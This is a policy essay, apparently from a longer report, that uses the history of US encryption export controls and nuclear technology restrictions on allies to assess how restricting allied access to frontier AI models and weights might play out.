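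An offline copy is harder to justify, but an allied defence ministry may have no other way to use a model on secret data. The other Five Eyes members already share intelligence with the United States, so American officials can examine their record of protecting secrets. That record gives some basis for ranking countries, although the ministry's own network still needs testing.

Ordinary companies have the least need for the file, and control over it would be weakest in their hands. Working closely with them could also reveal how the developer builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can pass on some of this know-how, which encrypting the weights would not prevent.

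Governments and developers could test whether any of these terms would hold. Skilled testers could try to steal a decoy file the size of a real model from each site, and record how much they took and how long the staff took to notice. They should run the same test at the developer's American sites. If a site in Warsaw did as well as one in Virginia, the risk of theft would be a poor reason to keep weights out of Poland.

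The developer could test an encrypted copy by withholding the key without warning and timing how long the model kept running. An ally with an offline copy would have to admit American inspectors and promise to report a suspected theft within days. Its government should agree to both before the weights arrive, because afterwards the United States could withhold little except the next model.

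## What happened when the US limited encryption exports to allies

For most of the 1990s, US export rules left American companies little choice but to sell strong encryption at home and a weaker version abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Among the allies, only Canada generally got the same products as Americans. The rules lasted long enough for allied governments and foreign competitors to react, so they are a useful test of what happens when the United States gives its allies weaker software.

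### Weak keys for export

Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version in the United States and Canada and a 40-bit version elsewhere. The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and police feared criminals would use encryption that investigators could not break.

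An encryption key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys one by one and will, on average, find the right one after trying half of them. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many, so the search takes that many times as long.

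Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, worked out how long the search would take with the hardware of late 1995. The first two rows of the table give their estimates, and the other two extend them by doubling the time for each extra bit:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search with $10,000 of ordinary programmable chips | Average search with $10 million of custom chips |
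|---|---|---|---|
| **40 bits** | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
| **56 bits** | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 18 months | 6 minutes |
| **64 bits** | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 380 years | About a day |
| **128 bits** | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 7 × 10²¹ years | 5 × 10¹⁶ years |

The export version was weak enough for amateurs to break. Two French graduate students recovered a 40-bit Netscape key in a few days, using idle computers at their university. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits, and 90 for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. They also noted that strong encryption takes little more computing than weak encryption, so the shorter keys didn't benefit foreign customers.

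### The 1996 transfer and key recovery

President Clinton signed an order on 15 November 1996 that moved export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) took these products off the munitions list on 30 December, and Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, took over the same day. According to *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. They therefore needed one to ship to allies such as Britain and Germany, just as they did for countries with no American alliance.

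In his 1996 order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, President Clinton declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. He added that the government could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. Companies could not overturn a control by showing how many foreign products were available.

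The government then let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years, until 1 January 1999, if they committed to building key recovery into later products. Key recovery lets someone other than the user retrieve the key, and officials with legal authority can demand it. Companies could export products that already had key recovery with keys of any length after one review.

Foreign customers got better protection from 56-bit keys than from 40-bit keys, but not for long. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At the end of that year the US government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products.

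### How allies responded

Key recovery would have been of limited use if foreign companies could sell products without it, so the US asked its allies to endorse it. The US government took the proposal to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that was drafting common principles on encryption.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997), adopted on 27 March, did not endorse key recovery. The guidelines state that national policies "may allow lawful access" to messages or keys, which left the decision to each government. Stewart Baker, a former NSA official on the American delegation, conceded that the United States had probably done more to raise awareness than to win support for key recovery, according to a press report reposted by Young (1997). Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate who advised the OECD, called the result an explicit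 rejection.

#### Lotus Notes in Sweden

In November 1997, Swedes learned how the American company Lotus had reconciled strong encryption keys with the US export rules. Sweden was neutral at the time but a close Western partner. Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, sold an email and document program called Notes, which had 400,000 to 500,000 Swedish users, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff of the defence department. *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden* (Metzger, 1997) reposted a translation of the report in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*.

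The foreign version used 64-bit keys, but Lotus made 24 bits of each key available to the US government. The NSA therefore had to search only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search all 64. This made the NSA's search about 17 million (2²⁴) times shorter, so with $10 million of the custom chips in the table, it would have taken a fraction of a second instead of about a day.

Lotus had announced the arrangement openly at a security conference almost two years earlier, as *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996) reported at the time. Ray Ozzie, whose company designed Notes, told the audience that "our customers have lost confidence in forty-bit crypto". According to his account in *Only NSA can listen, so that's OK* (Totten, 2007), a repost of an article from the German magazine Telepolis, some customers had told Lotus to call the 40-bit version "data scrambling" instead of encryption.

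The new version protected Swedes better than 40-bit keys against everyone except the NSA. Swedish officials were still alarmed. The defence department's data security chief had not known about the arrangement, and parliament's director said that no foreign government should have the keys to its information. About 60 companies that answered a survey by a Swedish employers' organisation firmly opposed depositing keys in the United States. Lotus could not tell the newspaper which American agencies held the keys or what rules governed their use.

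#### Germany and the Wassenaar compromise

The German cabinet adopted an encryption policy on 2 June 1999. It left people in Germany free to make, sell and use encryption of any strength, and promised to help German manufacturers compete. It also planned to review within two years whether encryption was hindering the police. The economics ministry later helped pay for GnuPG, a free encryption program. Germany thus refused to require key recovery at home and started supporting a substitute for American products.

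Allies accepted some export controls on encryption. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who coordinate their export lists, agreed on a compromise. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), they freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from control and ended a general exemption for mass-market encryption software, which brought stronger products under control. The United States had to accept freer trade in products with moderately long keys, while some allies had to tighten their rules on stronger ones. The members did not give key recovery products the special treatment that the United States wanted.

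In *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition of civil liberties groups, regretted the return of some controls and called export rules the most powerful remaining obstacle to encryption. Even so, the compromise shows that allies would accept common limits they had negotiated, though they had refused the American plan for access to keys.

### Whether foreign products replaced American ones

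The best-known evidence on whether foreign encryption products replaced American ones is a June 1999 survey from George Washington University, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). It counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in an earlier survey in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used methods with keys longer than 56 bits.

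The US had withheld strong encryption from the countries best able to make their own. The largest foreign producers of encryption products were mostly close US allies or partners, led by Britain with 139 products and Germany with 104. Japan went from 6 products to 18 in a year and a half, mainly because Mitsubishi introduced products using a Japanese encryption method with 128-bit keys.

The researchers started from the older database, posted a request for information to online discussion groups, checked trade publications and searched the web. This was a good way to show that foreign products existed, but the results have several limits:

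- They counted products, not sales, so a program with ten users counted as much as one with a million.
- They found some products that already existed, which made growth look faster. Mexico's total rose from one to six when they discovered one company's range.
- Only about a fifth of the products were strong by their definition.
- An industry coalition that wanted looser controls, Americans for Computer Privacy, helped to pay for the work.

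The researchers judged that foreign products were, on average, as good as American ones, based partly on products their colleagues at NAI Labs had bought over the years. NAI Labs belonged to Network Associates, an American security company with an interest in looser export rules.

A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets. In countries where nobody offered strong encryption, customers mostly kept buying American products. But customers could not easily measure a product's real strength, so they sometimes chose a foreign product that claimed to be stronger, even when the claim was false. The study found some damage to American sales, even though both agencies had a stake in the controls.

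Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, comes closer to showing cause and effect. German banks could not get strong encryption in American browsers, so Brokat sold them software that added it. A committee advising the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, because it had gone on to sell banks other software for online commerce. The committee worried about losing this wider market.

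Foreign companies also used the controls in their advertising, warning that American products involved red tape and might be weak. The committee found that foreign governments and local security firms often told customers that every American product had a back door. The claim was false, but the key recovery policy and Lotus Notes made it easier to believe.

Swedish ministries kept using Notes even though other encryption products were available. Encryption was one feature of a program that thousands of officials relied on daily, and replacing it would have been expensive. The controls probably kept many foreign users on weak encryption for several years and pushed the customers who cared most about security towards other suppliers.

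### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the government after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. Programmers write and read source code much as mathematicians use equations, and Bernstein argued that the licence requirement restricted his speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* discusses the rulings in this and similar cases.

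In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, by two votes to one, that Daniel Bernstein's source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case returned to a lower court. The ruling therefore never became binding precedent, though another appeals court held in April 2000 that the Constitution protects source code.

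Bernstein's argument applied to people who published ideas in a form others could read. An AI company that sells access to a hosted model does not publish its code or weights, so the argument would help it much less.

### The settlement of 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration largely ended the controls on 14 January 2000. Companies could export encryption of any key length to people and businesses almost anywhere after a technical review. Exports to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for widely sold retail products. Programmers could post free source code on the internet if they told the bureau where it was. Exports remained banned to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, and to parties under sanctions.

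The January rule also abolished an earlier list of countries that had received better terms for certain products. Nine months later the government created a new one. The European Union had decided to ease encryption exports within a group of 23 countries, and the Department of Commerce (2000) wanted American companies to compete on equal terms there. The new list also had 23 members: the EU's 15 states, Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. Exporters could ship to any customer in those countries, including governments, as soon as they had filed a request for review, and no longer had to wait 30 days.

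American officials drew up this allied tier mainly to match a European trade measure, and did not publish a security assessment of each country. Later members joined in groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) added the countries that had just entered the EU, and *Encryption Simplification* (2008) added Bulgaria, Canada, Iceland, Romania and Turkey.

#### The list today

The list is now Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 740*, which names 36 "favorable treatment" countries. They are all 27 EU members plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out what companies can export there without an individual licence:

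| Product | Customers in the 36 countries | Customers in most other countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary applications** | No wait | No wait |
| **Encryption chips and programming toolkits** | No wait after the exporter files a request | 30 days after filing |
| **Network break-in tools that use encryption** | No wait after filing, governments included | 30 days after filing, and not for governments |
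| **Tools for breaking encryption** | No wait after filing, but not for governments | 30 days after filing, and not for governments |

The review office is at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Companies in the 36 countries also get the better terms for their branches elsewhere, and can receive many controlled items for their own product development without review. Exporters must report sales of some products twice a year, except sales to Australia, Britain or Canada. The rules therefore favor these three close allies over the rest, though the difference places little burden on the others.

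The encryption list has lasted 26 years, while the AI Diffusion Rule never took effect. The list includes 16 of the 18 partners that BIS favoured in the 2025 rule, all except South Korea and Taiwan. It also includes Poland, Portugal, Greece and the other EU members that the rule left out, so it does not divide the EU's single market.

The lower tier also loses much less under the encryption rules than it would have under the 2025 rule. An Indian bank can buy the same browser as a Polish one, and its supplier usually faces at most a 30-day wait for more specialised products. Under the 2025 rule, an Indian company could not have expected to receive controlled model weights. Because the encryption ranking rarely stops a sale, governments and companies have had little reason to fight it. Their acceptance supports modest differences in paperwork between allies, but it is weak evidence that they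 would tolerate large differences in what they can use.

### FREAK and Logjam

The export versions caused trouble long after the government had stopped requiring them. Before a browser and a website can exchange encrypted data, they must agree on a secret key. Export rules had limited the numbers used in this step to 512 bits. This step uses a different method from the one in the table, and its 512-bit numbers give far less protection than the table's 128-bit keys. Many website operators kept support for the export setting so that old browsers could still connect.

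In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection could make a website offer an old 512-bit key, which some modern browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted by mistake. The attacker could then break the key and read the traffic. In one scan, about 36 per cent of sites with encrypted connections and browser-trusted certificates still supported such keys, and the NSA's own website was among the sites at risk.

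Logjam, disclosed two months later, exploited a flaw in the encryption standard itself. The browser asked for normal strength, and the attacker changed the request to export strength before it reached the site. The site's reply did not show which strength it had chosen, so the browser accepted weak key-exchange numbers as strong ones. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 8.4 per cent of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable, or about 45,000 of 539,000.

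The attack was practical because 82 per cent of the vulnerable sites used the same 512-bit number. After about a week of calculations on that number, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in about a minute. Browser makers responded by rejecting such short numbers.

Programmers' mistakes and obsolete settings that site operators had left on also contributed to the flaws, but without the export rules there would have been no export setting to exploit. American users were exposed too, because they visited the same sites and used the same software as foreigners.

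### Differences from hosted models

Encryption was hard to withhold because its methods were public. A competent programmer abroad could read a mathematical description and write a working program on an ordinary computer. At least 54 of the foreign products in the 1999 survey used IDEA, a Swiss method with a 128-bit key. In October 2000, the month the allied list appeared, the US government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard.

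Open-weight models resemble 1990s encryption because anyone can keep a copy. But a foreign engineer cannot rebuild a hosted model such as Claude Fable 5.2 from a published description alone, and a US order can cut off an ally's access within hours, as happened in June 2026. The 1999 count of foreign encryption products is therefore weak evidence that controls on hosted models would fail as the encryption controls did.

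The US limited encryption exports to keep foreign messages readable, including those of allied governments. It gains no comparable intelligence when a German bank has a weaker model. This is a reason to expect American officials to be more willing to give allies full access to models than they were to give them strong encryption.

Allies have more reason to worry about confidentiality with hosted models than they did with exported encryption software. Lotus had to build a feature to make Swedish messages easier for the NSA to read, whereas the provider of a hosted model can already read its customers' prompts and may have to give stored copies to American authorities under a legal order. A Swedish ministry could have changed its email program and kept its messages at home, but to use a hosted model it has to send its prompts to the provider.

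A provider can also replace a weaker hosted version for every customer at once, so allies would not be left with millions of outdated copies like the ones that made FREAK and Logjam possible. But software that customers had written or checked with the weaker version would remain in use, along with any flaws a stronger model would have found. The US would have to lift the restriction early enough for allies to recheck that software before attackers found the flaws.

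## What happened when the US withheld nuclear technology from allies

Nuclear technology was much harder to copy than encryption because it required uranium, very large plants and years of engineering, so it is a better test of whether capable allies will rebuild what Washington withholds. The United States cut allies off from weapons knowledge in 1946 and stopped taking new orders for reactor fuel in 1974.

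### Britain, Canada and the bomb

At first Britain was the country with secrets to protect. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. When President Roosevelt suggested collaboration in August 1941, Churchill replied without enthusiasm. According to the Nuclear Museum, he preferred to keep the more advanced British project separate, and British leaders saw the United States, which was not yet at war, as a security risk. In 1942 the Americans overtook the British and began to limit the information they shared with them.

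Roosevelt and Churchill restored co-operation with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. The two countries pooled their work and promised not to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed that neither would use it against anyone else, or pass information to other countries, without the other's consent. Churchill accepted an American veto over Britain's post-war commercial use of atomic energy. British scientists joined the American laboratories, while Canada supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal.

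Congress ended the partnership with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The act barred officials from giving any foreign country secret data on weapons. It also delayed exchanges on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. Like the June 2026 ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it treated Britain and Canada no better than the main rival. The Quebec Agreement was secret, so most members who voted did not know about it.

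The fear of leaks had some basis. In early 1946, as Congress debated the bill, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, who had worked in the Montreal laboratory, confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed on far more, and his arrest in 1950 set back talks on restoring co-operation. But Soviet agents also had American sources at Los Alamos, so excluding allies could prevent only some of the leaks.

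Britain had started its own preparations before the act. In December 1945, ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium, the other material used in bombs. In January 1947, a small group of them secretly decided to build the bomb. The cut-off was one reason among several. They also wanted Britain to remain a great power and doubted that the United States would always protect it.

Britain tested an atomic bomb on 3 October 1952. Within a month the United States had tested a thermonuclear device, the forerunner of the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and British hopes of restoring the partnership faded. The cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954. Britain still had only ten atomic bombs in 1955 and did not successfully test a hydrogen bomb until November 1957.

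The cut-off also shaped civil nuclear power. *Stalking Horses*, a study of the British programme from 1946 to 1956, describes the United States as both a vital source of knowledge and a commercial competitor. Canada, which never built a bomb, and Britain each developed power reactors that ran on natural uranium, so neither had to depend on American fuel plants.

### Access after "substantial progress"

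Congress loosened the ban in 1954 and loosened it much further on 2 July 1958. The president could now share weapon designs and materials, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a condition that only Britain met. The condition is still in section 144c of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024). The congressional committee responsible for the bill explained that theoretical knowledge or a few tests would not be enough, and that a country had to be able to make a variety of weapons with its own laboratories, factories and test site.

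The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. It let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan called it "the Great Prize". Between 1962 and 1991 Britain held 24 nuclear tests at the American site in Nevada.

Britain's own success was one reason the US changed its law. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 also contributed by making Washington more anxious to pool scientific work with allies. Later that month, two weeks before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test, President Eisenhower promised Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law.

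The condition made sense as a way to limit the spread of weapons, because helping a country that already had them did not create another nuclear power. But it rewarded an ally for building what the United States had tried to withhold. A similar rule for AI would give the best access to allies with their own frontier models, who would need it least. Washington could avoid this by instead requiring proven ability to protect or test a model. Britain's testing institute, which regained early access to American models in October 2026, is closer to meeting that standard than the 1958 condition.

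Allies could read the 1958 condition in the statute, but the threshold for "covered" AI models under Executive Order 14409 is classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI.

The United States also helped Britain before it qualified. Under Project E, which began in 1957, the United States supplied nuclear weapons for Royal Air Force aircraft until Britain had enough of its own. American personnel kept custody of the weapons, so Britain gained their protection but could not copy them or use them alone. Hosted access to an AI model divides control similarly, although the user can run the model without asking permission each time.

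### France

Unlike Britain, France had no wartime agreement to restore, and it got much less help. It tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. American officials still refused to assist its weapons programme, and in 1964 the Johnson administration formally barred help that would contribute to French strategic nuclear forces. The United States also held up the sale of powerful computers that French weapons scientists wanted. In 1966, France launched a national plan for its own computer industry.

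French engineers also built their own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte to make uranium for weapons, and they later used that experience to sell reactor fuel in competition with the United States.

The Nixon administration began secretly helping France in the early 1970s. To avoid handing over restricted data, American scientists listened to French colleagues describe their designs and told them whether they were on the right track. The arrangement became public in 1989.

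Britain waited 12 years after the McMahon Act for full co-operation, while France waited more than ten years after its first test for limited and covert help. Having a bomb was therefore not enough to win American assistance. Political trust also mattered, and President de Gaulle had taken France out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966.

US refusal did not stop Britain or France from getting the bomb, though it made their programmes more expensive and may have delayed them. West Germany, Italy and Canada did not build weapons, but they also had American military protection and later joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their restraint does little to show what refusal achieves on its own.

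### How the US sold reactor fuel

Most power reactors need uranium with 2 to 3 per cent uranium-235, but natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, so enrichment plants raise the proportion. Bombs need more than 90 per cent. Similar equipment can produce that, so a country that can make reactor fuel has much of what it needs to make weapons material.

From 1954 the United States shared civil nuclear technology with governments that formally agreed to use it peacefully and accept checks on nuclear material. American companies sold the reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency that owned all the American enrichment plants, enriched uranium that customers sent to it. Customers received the fuel without learning how the plants worked, much as users of a hosted model receive answers without the weights.

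According to a 1975 General Accounting Office report, the Atomic Energy Commission promised to supply enrichment for foreign reactors over their expected working lives, on essentially the same terms as for American ones. Its agreements offered foreign countries "equitable access", which officials had said meant first come, first served. The United States was then the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale.

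#### The closing of the order book

In 1973 the AEC began to require customers to sign contracts eight years before delivery. Those who needed their first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. European utilities showed little interest at first, partly because they expected to buy from two new European groups, Urenco and Eurodif. At the end of May they seemed likely to want fuel for only seven reactors, but by the deadline they had made 33 requests.

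GAO could not fully explain the rush, but it suggested that the oil crisis had sped up nuclear plans and that customers had begun to doubt whether the European plants would be ready on time. Signed and pending contracts covered 364,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, but the AEC could supply at most 320,000.

The AEC suspended new contracts in June, and officials had to choose among allies. On a first-come, first-served basis, Western Europe would have received one firm contract for its 33 requests and Japan 25 for its 27. The AEC reassigned six of Japan's contracts, two each to France and West Germany and one each to Spain and Puerto Rico. During the suspension it also signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel.

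On 6 August the AEC offered 45 foreign requesters contracts that depended on American regulators approving the reuse of plutonium as fuel, and announced that it would sign no more long-term contracts after these. The same day, two days before he announced his resignation, Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers in any event.

Officials had ranked customers under pressure and without published criteria. Unlike the June 2026 ban, the ranking responded to a real shortage, and the AEC met every American request. Allies therefore had reason to worry that the United States would put its own users first whenever capacity ran short. The same could happen with hosted AI models if computing power became scarce.

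The AEC expected private American companies to build the next plants. One group planned a plant costing nearly $3 billion and sought foreign investors, including Japan. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* notes that these investors would not have had access to classified American technology. By early 1975, two of the group's three original companies had withdrawn.

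### Urenco and Eurodif

The closing of the order book is sometimes blamed for creating America's European competitors, but the dates support a weaker claim. Montange (1986), for example, writes in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* that it forced foreign governments to develop rival plants. Montange was a lawyer who had advised clients in the uranium industry and was critical of how the government ran its enrichment business.

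| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **1960** | The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reach an understanding to keep centrifuge technology secret |
| **1964 to 1970** | British, West German and Dutch work leads to a joint centrifuge project |
| **4 March 1970** | The three countries sign the Treaty of Almelo, which sets up Urenco |
| **1973** | France and its partners form Eurodif |
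| **June to August 1974** | The AEC suspends and then ends long-term contracting |
| **1979** | Eurodif's plant in southern France starts production |
| **After 1979** | European customers cancel American contracts |

Both groups existed before the cut-off. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study of British official documents, traces Urenco partly to Britain's wish to join the European Common Market and weaken France's leading role in Europe. In July 1974, before the AEC's August announcement, a British minister mentioned in Parliament a European Community resolution on providing its own enrichment capacity (Hansard, 1974).

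An earlier American refusal is more closely linked to Urenco. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. The wartime American project abandoned the method because its machines kept breaking down, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how Eisenhower's officials later feared that other countries would use centrifuges to make weapons material, and adopted secrecy and export controls.

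The three European governments continued their own research but kept it secret. *More on Centrifuge History* (Wellerstein, 2012) introduces the work of the historian John Krige, who calls the centrifuge of the 1960s a "transnational co-production". Scientists in several countries had contributed to it, so no one government could claim all the knowledge or control its use.

The 1974 closure probably helped the European groups win customers. GAO warned at the time that the uncertainty might encourage other suppliers and cause the United States to lose its influence over nuclear policy abroad. It noted that countries were also turning to the Soviet Union, which charged slightly less than the AEC and offered more flexible terms. American allies bought fuel from their main rival out of commercial need, as some now use Chinese AI models.

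A letter from around 1979, published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says that the United States had accepted no new enrichment contracts for five years and was having trouble keeping its foreign customers. Montange quotes an official who counted 20 contracts lost since 1979, worth more than $5 billion. All but two involved West German, Spanish, Swedish or Swiss interests. West German business went to Urenco, and much of the Spanish business went to Eurodif, which Spain partly owned.

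European suppliers would have been attractive on price even if the AEC had never closed its order book. In the mid-1980s the US government charged $125 to $135 for a standard unit of enrichment work, while congressional analysts estimated Urenco's cost at about $90. American forecasts of demand had been about ten times too high, and the government was paying for electricity and new plants it did not need. It abandoned one unfinished centrifuge plant after spending $2.7 billion.

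By 1998 the United States supplied about 37 per cent of the world enrichment market, Eurodif 23 per cent and Urenco 11 per cent, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Urenco was winning about as many new long-term sales as its American competitor. When the last of the old American diffusion plants closed in 2013, Urenco owned the only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States. Urenco's *Full year 2024 audited financial results* (2025) put its orders at €18.7 billion at the end of 2024.

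US allies built a lasting alternative to American uranium enrichment, but it took a long time and they had to pool their money. According to a 1977 paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, enrichment was such a burden that most countries seeking their own capacity looked for partners.

### The theft of the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco's Dutch partner in 1972. In 1974 the firm had him translate secret German centrifuge designs, although he was not cleared to see them. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and took charge of its enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network passed centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Burr observes that the 1960 secrecy understanding could not stop Khan's theft.

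Supporters of tight controls can reasonably cite the case of A.Q. Khan. The Netherlands was a close ally, but a subcontractor's carelessness there had worldwide consequences. A ranking of countries would probably have rated the Dutch as trustworthy. A nationality rule would have excluded Khan, but properly enforcing the limits of his clearance would have done so too, without shutting out other foreign staff.

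Critics of this policy can argue that the United States helped create a target for spies by refusing to share enrichment technology. Allies might have had less reason to build their own plants if they had owned part of a well-guarded American one. But Dutch and German scientists had begun centrifuge research for their own reasons, and sharing American designs would have given spies more places to steal them from. The case for offering allies a dependable enrichment service is stronger than the case for giving them the technology.

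Refusing to share a technology can also leave the supplier with less control over it. The US could set conditions on fuel that it enriched itself, but it had much less influence over European centrifuges. It would similarly lose control if allied governments replaced hosted American models with less secure ones of their own.

### The dispute with Japan over Tokai

Japan depended on American nuclear fuel but wanted to reprocess it after use, which separates out plutonium that can go into new fuel or a bomb. American officials had urged Japan to build a pilot plant at Tokai, according to a US government paper published by the National Security Archive. The plant was ready in 1977, just as President Carter adopted a policy of discouraging reprocessing everywhere.

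Washington had a say because its agreement with Japan required both governments to decide together whether inspectors could adequately safeguard American fuel at Japan's reprocessing plant. Prime Minister Fukuda called the issue a matter of "life and death" for a country with little energy of its own. His negotiators also objected that the United States was treating Japan worse than Western Europe, where plants were already reprocessing fuel.

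American and Japanese experts examined 14 ways to run the plant. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, reduced them to three for Carter:

- run the plant as designed for a limited time, while testing better safeguards
- run it as designed with a limited amount of fuel, then switch to experiments that kept plutonium mixed with uranium
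- allow only the mixed process from the start.

The likely costs to Japan ranged from about $15 million to $400 million. The officials recommended the second option but admitted that no technical change would reliably stop a government from diverting the plutonium. Ambassador Mike Mansfield had warned that blocking the plant would damage relations with Japan, and The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits him with changing Carter's mind.

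In September Carter let the plant open without modification. It could process up to 99 tons of fuel, and Japan agreed to store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into reactor fuel, as *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan* reports.

Congress then tightened the rules with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required every customer to get American approval before reprocessing American-supplied fuel and directed the government to renegotiate older agreements. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) reports that Gerard Smith, Carter's representative on the issue, worried that close allies now saw the United States as an "unreliable" supplier. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* found little evidence that the act had reduced American export sales, although customers complained about delays and earlier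 American policies had contributed to lost sales.

The Reagan administration relaxed the controls on Tokai in October 1981. The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Japan Negotiations over Reprocessing, Plutonium Use* (2019) shows that Senator John Glenn opposed making "an exception for Japan". An agreement that Congress approved in 1988 went further and gave Japan advance consent to reprocess.

Each concession led other allies to compare their terms. South Korea later asked why it could not do what Japan did. The United States has nevertheless kept different terms for the two countries for decades without losing either alliance. Both could still buy fuel for their power stations, so allies can accept unequal access to a sensitive technology when they still get the ordinary service it provides. Withholding a general-purpose AI model from lower-ranked allies would affect far more of their economies.

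Carter's officials were also right about some of the risk. One warned that planned plants would produce far more plutonium than reactors could use. A few kilograms are enough for a bomb, and by 2017 Japan owned 48 tons with no clear use, 11 of them stored in Japan.

### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

A country that loses its supplier of reactor fuel has time to react. Montange explains that a typical reactor replaces a third of its fuel about every 18 months, and that in 1983 private stocks in the United States were enough for four or five years. Allies could not stockpile Fable 5 and lost access to it within hours in June 2026, so they have a stronger reason to want a supply guarantee or a second supplier than they had with reactor fuel.

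| | Reactor fuel | Hosted model | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user needs from the supplier** | New fuel every year or two | A connection every time | Nothing, unless it wants updates |
| **What the user can store** | Several years' supply | Past answers | The whole model |
| **What an inspector can check** | The weight and type of material | Accounts and requests | Known copies, but not hidden ones |

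International inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and investigate if some is missing. A thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so an inspector who finds every authorised copy intact cannot rule out others. Officials can count AI chips, which are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, but chips are a poorer measure of danger because hospitals and attackers can use the same ones.

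Ownership also differs. The US government owned the enrichment plants and, until 1964, all enriched uranium in the country, so it could decide alone whom to supply. Private companies own today's frontier models and profit from foreign customers, which gives allies a second party to bargain with. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of these companies to a president who can order a nuclear launch alone, because they too make decisions that could harm millions of people. But it also quotes two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to releasing a powerful general-purpose capability to the public.

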